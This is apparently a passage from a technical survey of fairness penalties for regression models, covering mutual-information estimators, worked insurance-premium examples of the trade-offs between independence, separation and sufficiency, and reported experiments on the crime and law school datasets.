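The estimated separation penalty is too low for the same reason, by the error D_SY of the classifier that uses both prediction and outcome. An analyst who wants the violation in nats also needs H(A|Y), which usually comes from another classifier with the outcome as its only input. If that classifier is poor, the estimate of H(A|Y) is too high, and the published figure may overstate the violation even though the penalty understates it. This error does not affect training, because H(A|Y) does not depend on the predictions.

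For sufficiency, the estimate is a difference equal to the true I(Y;A|S) plus D_S minus D_SY, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose the predictions are again ±1 in one group and ±2 in the other, and the outcome is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1. The prediction already identifies the group, so the outcome adds no information and the true violation is zero. But a linear classifier that uses only the prediction does no better than chance, while one that also uses the outcome is always right, so the estimate is 0.693. The estimate is too low if instead the outcomes are ±1 in one group and ±2 in the other, and the predictions are unrelated to group or outcome. The true violation is then 0.693, but neither linear classifier can distinguish the groups, so the estimate is zero.

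Minimising a lower bound on information about the group may not remove that information, because the optimiser can also reduce the bound by moving the information to where the classifier cannot detect it. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, which is about classification, raises this objection to methods that train a model against a classifier of people's groups. If the family of classifiers is limited, the gap between the bound and the true value can be arbitrarily large, and a stronger classifier may later detect information that the first one missed. The paper's experiments also show that testing a model with such a classifier can make unfair results appear fair.

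The objection is weaker when the regression predicts a single number. That paper's classifiers worked on a vector of many learned features, whereas here the classifier has one input, or two for separation. A modest number of extra features can make D_S small, and an analyst can plot the predictions by group to see what the classifier has missed. Steinberg and colleagues recommend such plots because low classification accuracy can mean either that the predictions are fair or that the classifier is poor.

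A further precaution is to use two classifiers. The training classifier supplies the penalty and has to be fast. The audit classifier measures the violation on held-out data after training. It runs only once per model, so it can be slower and more flexible. In experiments with real data, Steinberg and colleagues trained with least squares but measured violations with a more flexible logistic regression and with a method that uses no classifier.

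### Tests on simulated data

The first paper's simulation, described earlier, has four scenarios. A logistic regression on random radial basis functions, which can fit curved patterns, estimated the group from the prediction S, the outcome Y or both. Balanced accuracy is the share of each group classified correctly, averaged over the groups, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The paper's discussion of the third scenario shows that its table has the S and Y headings swapped. The version below corrects this.

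| Difference between the groups | Accuracy from S | Accuracy from Y | Accuracy from both | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Average prediction | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.271 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| Average outcome | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | −0.015 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Spread of predictions | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.258 |

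The last three columns are normalised violations. When one group's predictions are shifted, the prediction alone identifies the group only moderately well, because the spread of outcomes is much larger than the shift. A classifier that is also given the outcome can detect the shift and is almost always right, so separation scores 0.890 and independence only 0.271.

Unlike these scenarios, the 100 that Steinberg and colleagues built for the second paper have known true values to compare the estimates with. Each had two groups, and within each group outcomes and predictions followed a joint normal distribution. The researchers changed the averages, variances and correlations to produce differences between the groups in outcomes, predictions and accuracy. They computed the true mutual information to high precision by Monte Carlo integration, which averages over a very large number of random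 draws. The least-squares estimates were reasonably close to the true values, but less accurate than those of the slower methods, a logistic regression with random Fourier features and a nearest-neighbour estimator.

Normal distributions are a favourable case for a quadratic basis because the log-odds that a person belongs to one group rather than the other are exactly quadratic in outcome and prediction. The least-squares classifier still does not fit perfectly, because it models the probabilities as quadratic, not the log-odds. Premiums with a long upper tail or several peaks would be harder to fit.

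The main advantage of least squares is speed. Steinberg and colleagues timed training on growing subsets of the law school data, using the same regression code throughout. Training time with their penalty grows in proportion to n. The penalties of Berk and colleagues compare every person in one group with every person in the other, so two groups of 2,500 produce 6.25 million pairs, and doubling the data quadruples that number.

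### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour method in these tests comes from Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*. For each driver, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest premium among drivers of the same group, then counts the drivers from all groups within that distance. With k = 5, if the fifth-nearest premium in the group is £8 away and 20 drivers in total are within £8, the group's local share is about a quarter. If the group makes up half of all drivers, this driver contributes roughly ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. The average of these contributions estimates I(S;A). It is the same average log-ratio as before, but uses local counts instead of a classifier. The exact formula includes small corrections for counting, and Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if k grows with the number of drivers,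 but more slowly than that number.

This method needs no basis and can handle premiums that are partly continuous and partly discrete. Many insurers have a minimum premium that a large share of drivers pay. For those drivers the distance to the nearest neighbours is zero, and the algorithm switches to counting ties. Separation and sufficiency need a conditional version. Mesner and Shalizi (2019) provide one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* and also prove that it converges.

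Neighbour counts work well for auditing but poorly as a penalty, because they provide no useful gradient. Moving a premium by a penny usually changes no count, and occasionally changes one by a whole unit. Steinberg and colleagues also rule out the method for training because it is too slow.

### Categories and small batches

When the outcome, the prediction and the group are all categories, the penalty can again be estimated by counting. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* gives a version for classifiers that output a probability for each class. It sorts people by true outcome, averages the predicted probabilities within each group, and measures the divergence of each group's average from the average for everyone with that outcome. The weighted sum of these divergences estimates the separation violation. The averages change smoothly with the model's coefficients, so the estimate has a usable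 gradient without a second model. The estimate tends to be too high in small samples.

The method works only for discrete outcomes and groups. A model that assigns each driver a probability for each of five price bands could use it if claims costs were also grouped into bands. An ordinary regression outputs a single number, not probabilities, and sorting that number into bands would remove the gradient.

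Monnier and colleagues use similar counts in MIFair. Both methods recompute the counts on each mini-batch, the small random subset of people on which a neural network takes one training step. Steinberg's algorithm instead goes through the whole dataset at every step, which is practical for a linear model but takes a lot of computation for a large network. However, each mini-batch must contain enough people from every group. In the photographs that Monnier and colleagues used, one subgroup was hundreds of times larger than another, so a batch of 100 would often contain nobody from the smaller one. Their results were also slightly weaker for a criterion that uses only people with positive outcomes, which leaves less data for each estimate. They leave continuous outputs to future work.

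### Continuous sensitive attributes

A classifier can predict age only if ages are grouped into bands. *FairReweighing* replaces the two classifiers used for separation with two linear regressions. One predicts the attribute from the outcome and the prediction, the other from the outcome alone. (The printed formula for the second uses the prediction, evidently by mistake.) Each regression gives a normal density centered on its fitted value, with a standard deviation (σ₁ or σ₂) equal to the typical size of its errors. The estimate is the average log-ratio of the two densities.

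The formula simplifies. The average log-density of a normal distribution whose variance equals the mean squared error is −½ ln(2πσ²) − ½, so the difference between the two averages is

ln(σ₂/σ₁) = −½ ln(1 − r²),

where r is the partial correlation between prediction and age once the outcome is known (if both regressions are ordinary least squares). This brings the measure back to the correlations of the 1970s, with the same limitation. Suppose a car insurer charges 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds £900 and 50-year-olds £300, with equal numbers at 20 and 80. The premium reveals a lot about age, but the correlation is zero. In a simulation in which the task was to predict how high people can jump, the estimate for gender was 0.089, against 0.157 from the classifier method, and both fell close to zero after treatment. The paper uses the estimate only to measure violations, and reduces them by reweighting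 the training data.

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, handle curved relationships and several continuous attributes at once, but pursue a weaker goal. Their penalty is the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute. It is zero when all the averages are equal, so it would be zero for the ±1 and ±2 predictions. They estimate the averages by training a neural network h to predict s from a. As in Steinberg's algorithm, this second model must be refitted whenever the predictions change, but a neural network has no closed-form fit.

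They offer two solutions. One uses an exact formula for the gradient of the penalty, twice the average of [h(a) − mean of h] × ∂s/∂θ. The formula accounts for how the best h responds to θ, so the program can hold h constant while it computes the gradient. The other takes a few extra training steps on h and differentiates through them, which needs more memory and ignores any later adjustment of h. In a simulation with a known answer, the formula came close to the best attainable trade-off over almost the whole range. The second method covered a shorter range, and penalties based on linear association missed the disparity altogether. But across 21 regression tasks with artificially chosen sensitive attributes, the second method had the lowest error most often.

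### Upper bounds

*FairEnc* (2026), which trains a classifier to detect glaucoma from eye images, minimises an upper bound on dependence instead of a lower bound. It argues that a lower bound can collapse without any real reduction in dependence.

*Controllable Guarantees* builds an upper bound from the information that a representation keeps about a person's inputs, minus the information it still keeps about them once the group is known. The representation must include random noise, because a regression that computes a continuous prediction deterministically from continuous inputs keeps infinite information about them, which makes the bound useless.

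*FairEnc* uses the bound from *CLUB*, which needs only the classifier's probabilities:

I(S;A) ≤ average of ln P(a|s) over real people − average of ln P(a|s) over random pairs.

In a random pair, the prediction comes from one person and the group from another. Cheng and colleagues prove the bound with Jensen's inequality and show that the two sides are equal only when S and A are independent. For the eight drivers, the first average is −0.562 and the second is (ln ¾ + ln ¼)/2 = −0.837, so the bound is 0.275 nats, about twice the true value of 0.131. For the ±1 and ±2 predictions, the bound is infinite because some random pairs have probability zero.

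The guarantee requires the true P(a|s). Cheng and colleagues prove that if a classifier replaces it, the result is either still an upper bound or wrong by no more than the classifier's error, D_S. That error can be as large as the whole violation. For example, the linear classifier gives everyone in the ±1 and ±2 groups a probability of ½, so both averages are ln ½ and the supposed upper bound is zero. Adding s² to the basis corrects this, as it does the lower bound.

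## How much fit each fairness criterion costs

If we ignore estimation error, how much a fairness penalty reduces accuracy depends on the criterion and on how strictly the analyst enforces it. A model with only one coefficient to choose is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A worked model

Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of drivers, A = +1 and A = −1, and records each driver's claims cost in hundreds of pounds above or below the average:

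Y = 0.5A + U + noise.

U is the part of the cost that mileage, driving record and similar inputs predict. It is unrelated to the group and is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is also normal, with variance 0.75, and nothing predicts it. Drivers in group +1 therefore cost £100 more on average, and the variance of the costs is 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.

The insurer predicts S = bA + U and chooses only b. The gap between the groups' average premiums is 2b, in hundreds of pounds. The mean squared error is 0.75 + (0.5 − b)², where 0.75 is unavoidable and (0.5 − b)² is the excess error. R², the share of the variance that the model explains, is one minus half the mean squared error.

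For a small b, a driver who pays premium s belongs to group +1 with a probability of about ½(1 + bs). A probability of ½(1 + t) has an entropy roughly t²/2 below ln 2, and s² averages about 1, so I(S;A) is about b²/2. With the independence penalty, the insurer minimises

(0.5 − b)² + γb²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = 0.5/(1 + γ/2).

| Fairness weight γ | b | R² | Information b²/2, in nats | Extra error per nat removed since the row above |
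|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.620 | 0.080 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.594 | 0.031 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.005 | 3.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 18 |

Each figure in the last column lies between the fairness weights of the two rows it compares. The slope of the frontier at any point is (1 − 2b)/b, which equals γ.

Removing the last of the information adds the most error per nat. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 8 removes 96% of the information and adds 64% of the error that exact independence would add. Removing the remaining 4% adds the other 36%. The error curve is flat around its minimum at b = 0.5, so the first small cut in b adds almost no error. The information curve is flat around b = 0, so the final cuts remove almost no information but still add error. Going from b = 0.01 to zero adds 0.0099 to the error and removes only 0.00005 nats. For the same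 reason, b = 0.5/(1 + γ/2) stays above zero for every finite γ, and exact independence is never reached.

The approximation b²/2 is slightly too high. The exact information at b = 0.5 is 0.111 nats, and an insurer who used exact information would need a weight of about 2.1 rather than 2 to reach b = 0.25. At b = 0.1 the approximation is less than 1% too high.

So far the coefficient on U has been fixed at 1. If the insurer trains it too, so that S = bA + cU, the information depends on the ratio b/c, and raising c lowers the penalty just as reducing b does. At γ = 2 the best values are b = 0.264 and c = 1.059. The violation is still about 0.031 nats, and R² rises slightly to 0.595. The larger c spreads premiums more widely within each group, which partly hides the gap between the groups. It also makes the model overcharge high-risk drivers and undercharge low-risk ones in both groups. The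 coefficient c is furthest from 1 near γ = 2 and returns to 1 as γ grows.

### Three criteria, three coefficients

Each criterion holds at a different value of b. Independence requires b = 0. Sufficiency holds at b = 0.5, because the premium then equals the driver's expected cost and the remaining noise is unrelated to the group.

Separation falls between the two. Among drivers who turn out to cost the same, those from the cheaper group have a higher U on average, by 1/1.75 = 0.571, or £57. A £57 difference in the other direction cancels this exactly, so separation holds at b = 0.286. The information figures below are exact.

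| b | Gap in average premiums | R² | I(S;A), independence | I(S;A\|Y), separation | I(Y;A\|S), sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £100 | 0.625 | 0.111 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.286 | £57 | 0.602 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 0 | £0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.143 |

In this model, sufficiency costs nothing, separation costs 0.023 of R², and independence costs 0.125. Enforcing any one of them breaks the other two.

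This conflict is not peculiar to the example. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives an identity that always holds:

I(S;A|Y) + I(Y;A) = I(Y;A|S) + I(S;A).

Both sides equal the information that S and Y together give about the group. I(Y;A) depends only on the data and is 0.067 nats here, so the independence and sufficiency violations must add up to at least 0.067 for any model. When separation holds, they add up to exactly 0.067, as in the middle row. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, point out that any further reduction in one then increases the other by the same amount. For the eight drivers in the earlier example, cost and group were unrelated, so I(Y;A) was zero and the separation violation of 0.216 was the sum of the other two, 0.085 and 0.131.

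Hamman and Dutta also split the joint information into four parts, none of which can be negative:

| Where the information about the group is | Violations it adds to |
|---|---|
| Only in the prediction | Independence and separation |
| In both the prediction and the outcome | Independence |
| Only in the outcome | Sufficiency |
| Only in the combination of the two | Separation and sufficiency |

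The last row describes unfairness that an independence penalty cannot detect. Suppose half of each group of job applicants is qualified, and a model accepts the qualified applicants from one group and the unqualified ones from the other. Acceptance rates are equal, so independence holds, but separation and sufficiency fail by ln 2, the largest possible amount.

Penalising violations of one criterion can also reduce violations of another, even when the two criteria cannot both be met exactly. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, trained classifiers on three standard datasets with each of the three penalties. Penalising independence violations also reduced separation violations, and vice versa, but penalising separation violations did not reduce sufficiency violations, or vice versa. In the worked model, the independence penalty also reduces the separation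 violation at first. As γ rises from 0 to 1.5, b falls from 0.5 to 0.286 and the separation violation falls to zero, but above 1.5 the violation grows again. An analyst who uses one penalty as a substitute for another therefore has to measure both violations.

### The cost of independence for any regression

*A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) gives a result for independence that covers regressions of any form. It starts from the most accurate predictor, which may use the group as an input, and measures that predictor's unfairness by how far each group's distribution of predictions lies from a common average distribution. The distance is the squared Wasserstein distance, which matches the two distributions percentile by percentile and averages the squared differences.

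This measure is in the same units as squared error and equals the lowest excess error possible under exact independence. In the worked model, each group's premiums lie £50 from the common distribution at every percentile, so the excess error is 0.5² = 0.25, as in the table. If the costlier group made up only 10% of drivers, its premiums would fall by £90 and everyone else's would rise by £10. The excess error would then be 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Chzhen and Schreuder note that weighting the groups equally, or in inverse proportion to their size, would shift more of the adjustment onto the majority.

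Partial fairness adds much less error than exact fairness. The best predictor that reduces unfairness to a fraction α of its original level combines the original predictor, with weight √α, and the exactly fair one, with weight 1 − √α. Its excess error is (1 − √α)² times that of exact independence, so halving the unfairness adds less than 9% as much error. The combined predictor preserves the ranking of people within each group and, with proportional weights, leaves the overall average prediction unchanged.

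Chzhen and Schreuder also prove that a weight of γ/2 on their measure leaves a fraction 1/(1 + γ/2)² of the unfairness. In the worked model this gives b = 0.5/(1 + γ/2), the same solution as before, because their measure is b² and the information is about b²/2. The two penalties have different effects once c is free to vary. The Wasserstein distance depends on the gap in pounds, and widening both groups' distributions equally does not reduce it, so c stays at 1 under that penalty.

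The error added by requiring independence does not shrink as the data grow. Any method that reliably cuts the unfairness to a fraction α has an excess error of at least (1 − √α)² times the original unfairness, apart from any lower bound that estimation imposes. This formula applies only to squared error, but *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends regression with exact independence to other losses, including those for predicting a chosen percentile and for limiting the influence of outliers.

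### The shape of the frontier for separation

No comparable formula exists for separation, but *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* proves results on the frontier's shape for both regression and classification. It measures accuracy, which it calls utility, by I(S;Y), the information that the prediction gives about the outcome. Allowing a larger violation never lowers the best attainable utility. But if the insurer must use a single model, the frontier can have bends and jumps, and the loss of utility need not grow steadily as the violation falls.

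Randomising between models removes these irregularities. For each driver, the insurer tosses a weighted coin to choose between two models and records which one it used. Utility and violation are then weighted averages of the two models' values, so the insurer can reach every point on the straight line between them. The paper proves that randomising between at most two models is enough to reach any point on the improved frontier, or to come as close to it as desired. On that frontier, each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. The drawback is that two identical drivers may pay different premiums because of the coin toss.

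The shape matters for anyone using a penalty because a weighted sum can skip good models, as in the earlier cosine example. Suppose an insurer has three candidates:

| Model | Violation, in nats | Increase in mean squared error, in squared pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.12 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 0.06 | 6,000 |
| Flat premium | 0 | 10,000 |

The unrestricted model has the lowest total when γ is below 83,333, and the flat premium has the lowest when γ is above it. At 83,333 both total 10,000, while the intermediate model totals 11,000. The intermediate model does not have the lowest total at any fairness weight, although it is the best single model for an insurer whose limit is 0.06 nats. This is because it lies above the straight line between the other two, and minimising a weighted sum finds only points on or below such lines. Choosing between the other two by a fair coin toss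 would also average 0.06 nats and would add only 5,000 to the error on average. An insurer that refuses to randomise has to impose the limit directly or compare the candidates one by one.

The frontier in the worked model has no such gaps. At a violation of V nats, the excess error is (0.5 − √(2V))². This is convex in V, so each point on the frontier except exact independence has a γ that selects it.

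### When separation must cost accuracy

A perfect predictor satisfies separation, so separation and accuracy do not always conflict. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* identifies conditions that make the conflict unavoidable. The main one is that, once the outcome is known, the other inputs provide no further information about the group. The groups must also overlap, meaning that no outcome rules out any group. Under these conditions, no model that satisfies separation exactly can have higher utility than the best model that ignores the group, so using the group to improve on that model must violate separation.

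The worked model fails the first condition because U reveals something about the group even when the cost is known, which is where the £57 came from. The conclusion also fails, because the model with b = 0.286 uses the group, satisfies separation and has an R² of 0.602, compared with 0.500 for the model that ignores the group. So deleting the group from the inputs is not always the most accurate way to achieve separation.

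In the paper's classification experiment on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, which were used to predict which customers would take out a term deposit, utility fell steeply only when the violation was close to zero, so permitting a very small violation recovered nearly all the lost utility. The decline was gentler on census data about income and on records of US defendants used to predict reoffending. The income data also came close to meeting the theorem's conditions. On the income data, a network trained without the group variable had almost no separation violation, while one trained with it had higher utility and a clear violation.

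As a quick test, an analyst can train two models like these networks, one with the group and one without it, and divide the difference in utility by the difference in violation. If both models are on the randomised frontier, the result is the minimum loss of utility per unit of violation removed from then on, since this loss never falls as the violation shrinks. On data like the bank's, the true loss per unit near zero violation would be far above this minimum.

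### Why ordinary training comes close to sufficiency

Requiring sufficiency did not worsen the fit in the worked model because least squares already gave b = 0.5. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, explain why this is common. They study yes-or-no outcomes and define the sufficiency gap as the average difference between two forecasts, one based on the score alone and the other on the score and the group. The best predictor that uses every input and the group has no gap. If it had one, knowing the group would improve the forecast, so a better predictor would exist.

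A nearly optimal model must have a small gap. With squared error, the gap is at most four times the square root of the model's excess error over the best predictor, so an excess of 0.0004 limits the gap to 0.08. For a single group, the limit is twice the square root of the ratio of the excess error to the group's share of the population. With the same excess error, a group that makes up 1% of the population could have a gap of up to 0.4.

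Accuracy has the opposite effect on separation. Liu and colleagues prove that a model close to the minimum error must violate separation if outcome rates differ between groups and the outcome is partly unpredictable. Suppose two groups of equal size have rates of 30% and 50%, and half the variance in outcomes is noise. Among people with the same outcome, the best predictor's group averages then differ from the overall average by at least 0.05. In experiments with logistic regression on census records of 48,842 people, the sufficiency gap shrank as the training data grew, approaching zero for race, but the separation gap did not shrink.

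Sufficiency can still fail. The sufficiency gap grew with fewer inputs or a stronger parameter penalty. It can also be large when the group matters for the outcome but the model has no information about it. In the worked model, a law against using the group would leave the insurer with S = U. Ordinary training would then satisfy independence but produce the largest sufficiency violation in the table, 0.143 nats. In the census data, leaving out the group made little difference.

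The result is also weaker for regression because it compares only average outcomes. If two groups have the same expected claims at every premium but one group's claims are more variable, I(Y;A|S) is still positive. Steinberg and colleagues' finding that plain linear regressions satisfied sufficiency is encouraging, but it comes from only two datasets.

Converting predictions into decisions can also undo sufficiency. Benger and Ligett explain that applying a single cut-off generally does this even when the score is perfectly calibrated. The groups usually have different distributions of scores above the cut-off, so the people accepted from each group have different average outcomes. Independence and separation still hold after a cut-off, because a decision based only on the score cannot contain more information about the group than the score does.

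Liu and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is an adequate standard only for people who would already trust an unconstrained model with enough data.

### Is the cost overstated?

All these losses of fit are measured against the recorded outcome, which may not be the right one to predict. Suppose the 0.5A in the worked model is an error in the records, and the true outcome is U plus noise. Moving from b = 0.5 to b = 0 then lowers R² from 0.625 to 0.500 against the records, but raises it from 0.429 to 0.571 against the true outcome, whose variance is 1.75.

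Chzhen and Schreuder use a model of the same form and call the group term "systematic bias". That name fits arrest records better than insurance claims. Hertweck and Räz note that tools for predicting crime are trained on arrests, which may be a poor substitute for crimes committed, whereas claims payments are real costs to the insurer, whatever caused them. A real difference of 0.5 and a recording error of 0.5 would produce the same data on Y, A and U, so the objection needs outside evidence, such as a survey of offending that does not rely on the police. If only 0.2 of the 0.5 is a recording error, the most accurate value is b = 0.3, and a penalty strong enough to push b below 0.1 makes the predictions less accurate than no penalty.

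Another objection is that fairness need not reduce accuracy, even if the recorded outcomes are taken as given. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) give two reasons in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*. A fairness penalty can reduce overfitting, as a parameter penalty does. Several models may also be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people, so an analyst can pick the fairest.

Islam and colleagues tested this with neural-network classifiers on four datasets. They first trained 96 ordinary networks with different settings and kept the one that was most accurate on held-out cases. They then trained 960 networks for each of two fairness methods, also varying the fairness weight, and looked for the fairest network that was at least as accurate on those cases. On the data about US defendants, many of the fair networks were at least as accurate as the best ordinary one. The comparison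 somewhat favours the fairness methods, because each had ten times as many attempts. Islam and colleagues accept that the trade-off generally holds when the fairness requirement is strong.

Both reasons are weaker for linear regression. Squared error has a single best set of coefficients unless some inputs duplicate others, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common because the error changes little near its minimum. In the worked model, γ = 0.5 removes 36% of the information and lowers R² by only 0.005. Overfitting justifies only a small fairness weight in that model, and this weight shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

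## Measured trade-offs, and comparison with other penalties

In the worked model we know every distribution, so we can write the frontier as a formula. With real data, an analyst has to trace it by training models at many fairness weights and measuring each one's error and fairness violation on held-out cases. Steinberg and colleagues did this for linear regression in 2020, comparing their information penalties with the older penalties of Berk and colleagues. Several later papers question whether full independence is worth the loss of fit, and propose weaker or different penalties.

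### The 2020 regression experiments

The first dataset, Communities and Crime, describes 1,994 communities in the United States by 128 features, such as population density, average income and unemployment. The models predicted the number of violent crimes reported. Communities where more than half the residents identified as Black formed one group and the rest formed the other. The second dataset came from the Law School Admission Council's national study of law students. The models predicted a student's grade average from demographic and academic records, with race as the sensitive attribute. Steinberg and colleagues used a random 5,000 of more than 20,000 students so that they could train every model at a full range of weights, and found that the smaller sample did not drastically reduce accuracy.

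Every model was a linear regression with squared error and the usual parameter penalty, and only the fairness penalty differed. The weights of different penalties have no common scale, so the researchers compared the penalties by their results. For each weight, they measured R² and the normalised information for independence and separation on held-out data, using five-fold cross-validation. A penalty is better if it keeps a higher R² at the same fairness violation.

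On the crime data, the quadratic version of the information penalty gave the best trade-off for both criteria. The linear version did badly because its classifier misses curved relationships. For separation, its penalty has little further effect once the prediction and the group have no partial correlation given the outcome. On the law school data, the linear version mostly satisfied both criteria, and the other penalties performed much as they had on the crime data.

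The researchers left out sufficiency, which the plain regressions already satisfied, so the experiments give no evidence on how well the sufficiency penalty works when a model violates sufficiency.

### Penalties on pairs of people

Written out in full, Berk and colleagues' two penalties on cross-group pairs are:

- individual: the average of d(yᵢ,yⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)²
- group: the square of the average of d(yᵢ,yⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

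The factor d(yᵢ,yⱼ) = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²) gives more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. The group penalty averages the differences in prediction before squaring, so a difference that favours one group in one pair can cancel a difference that favours the other group in another pair. Both penalties are convex, unlike mutual information, so for a linear model with squared error, any local minimum is also a global minimum.

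If d is 1 for every pair, the group penalty is the squared gap between the groups' average premiums, which is 4b² in the worked model. The individual penalty is 4b² + 2, where the 2 comes from ordinary differences between low-risk and high-risk drivers. A model that satisfies independence exactly therefore still has an individual penalty of 2, and the only way to lower it is to make everyone's premiums more similar.

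In the 2020 experiments on the crime data, the individual penalty could not satisfy independence or separation, and Steinberg and colleagues concluded that it seemed to encode a different idea of fairness. The group penalty was about as efficient as the quadratic information penalty at some weights, but it never fully satisfied either criterion, and at large weights the model moved away from separation again.

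To compare costs across datasets, Berk and colleagues defined the "price of fairness". Let α be the share of the unrestricted model's fairness penalty that the analyst will tolerate. Then

PoF(α) = (lowest error of any model within that limit) / (error of the unrestricted model).

In the worked model, using the group penalty with d = 1, halving the penalty's value raises error by 3%, cutting it by 90% raises error by 16%, and reducing it to zero raises error by 33%. These percentages depend on how predictable the outcome is. If the noise had a variance of 3 instead of 0.75, removing the gap would add the same amount of error, but this would be an increase of only 8%.

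Berk and colleagues measured how much prediction error rose as they tightened the fairness limit on six datasets, two with regression and four with classification. In the regression tasks, error rose steadily on the crime data but only mildly on the data about the length of prison sentences. On most of the datasets, individual fairness raised error more than group fairness did. Training a separate model for each group barely improved the trade-off on held-out data, although in theory it should have helped. Their law school results are not comparable with those of Steinberg and colleagues, because Berk and colleagues used classification to predict who would pass the bar exam and took gender as the sensitive attribute.

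Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, in *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, give figures for several regression methods. The "gap" in the table is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two groups in the share of predictions below any cut-off. It is zero when predictions are independent of group. Recalibration, their own method, adjusts a model's predictions after training.

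| Model | Crime: squared error | Crime: gap | Law school: squared error | Law school: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.033 | 0.55 | 0.107 | 0.15 |
| with Berk and colleagues' penalty | 0.037 | 0.16 | 0.121 | 0.10 |
| with recalibration | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.117 | 0.04 |
| Kernel regression | 0.024 | 0.52 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
| with a kernel penalty | 0.033 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| with recalibration | 0.032 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.02 |
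| Random forest | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
| with recalibration | 0.031 | 0.09 | 0.061 | 0.03 |

Berk and colleagues' penalty raised the error by 12% on the crime data and 13% on the law school data. The table shows only one setting per method, so it does not show which of two methods is better when one has the smaller error and the other the smaller gap. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of fairness method. On the crime data, a recalibrated random forest had about the same error as a linear regression with no fairness adjustment, but its gap was 0.09 instead of 0.55. On the law school data, the forest's error was 0.061, compared with 0.107 for the regression. If a fairness penalty makes a linear model too inaccurate, changing the model may therefore help more than changing the penalty.

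### When only averages matter

Independence requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions. Petrulionyte and colleagues argue that this reduces accuracy needlessly when the concern is only that some people get lower predictions on average. In one of their examples, a job advertising site may want to recommend jobs with comparable average salaries to every demographic profile, but people also differ in how much they value flexible hours or a short commute. Making the whole distribution of recommendations identical across profiles could make them less useful to everyone.

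DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute, is b² in the worked model. The two groups in that model have the same spread of premiums, so equal average predictions already imply that predictions are independent of the attribute. Requiring only equal averages therefore preserves no more accuracy than requiring independence. It preserves more only when the groups' premiums differ in spread or shape.

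Petrulionyte and colleagues simulated such a case. The average of one input, X₁, changes with the attribute. The other input, X₂, always averages zero, but its spread changes with the attribute, and it accounts for most of the variation in the outcome. Their formulas imply these results for the best linear model:

| Requirement | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
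| None | 0.98 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Equal averages | 0 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Full independence | 0 | 0 | 6.01 | 0 |

Under full independence, the linear model must drop X₂ as well, because an unusually high or low prediction would be evidence that the person belongs to a part of the population where X₂ varies widely. This extreme case shows that the weaker requirement can preserve most of a model's accuracy when full independence would eliminate all of it.

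For a broader test, they built a benchmark from 21 of 105 public regression tasks. In each, they designated between 3 and 20 numerical columns as the sensitive attribute, choosing columns correlated with both the outcome and the remaining inputs. They kept a task only if removing the attribute's influence would raise the error by at least 2% of the outcome's variance, so the benchmark excludes tasks on which fairness would barely reduce fit. The chosen columns are not necessarily ones that anyone would consider sensitive.

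They set a tight, a medium and a loose limit on DPVar for each task and counted how often each method had the lowest test error among those that met the limit on validation data. Over 231 runs, the version of their method that differentiates through extra training steps won most often at all three limits. The version that uses an exact gradient formula came second at the tight and loose limits, but at the medium limit it narrowly lost to an adapted version of an older method that estimates the averages by smoothing. Both versions of their method fitted the predictions to only half of the training outcomes, because they used the other half of the data to estimate the averages. The competing methods fitted their predictions to all of the training outcomes.

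They also used the crime data, where the sensitive attribute was ten percentages describing the race, age, birthplace and English proficiency of a community's residents. The outcome had a variance of about 1. When they chose models by squared error plus twice DPVar, the exact-gradient version had an error 0.020 lower than the smoothing method and a DPVar 0.062 lower, and its total was lower in all five random splits. When they weighted DPVar by ten instead, its advantage in the total shrank to 0.025, and its total was lower in four splits. The other version then did worse than the smoothing method in all five. Because the splits reuse the same communities, the researchers treat the pattern as consistent but not as proof of a real difference.

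A much simpler method, which penalises the squared covariance between the prediction and each of the ten percentages, did equally well over most of the range. For a linear model, the best coefficients under this penalty have an exact formula. The full search took 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for the exact-gradient version and 111 seconds for the smoothing method. The covariance penalty missed the curved relationship in the simulation, but modelling curved relationships brought little benefit on the crime data.

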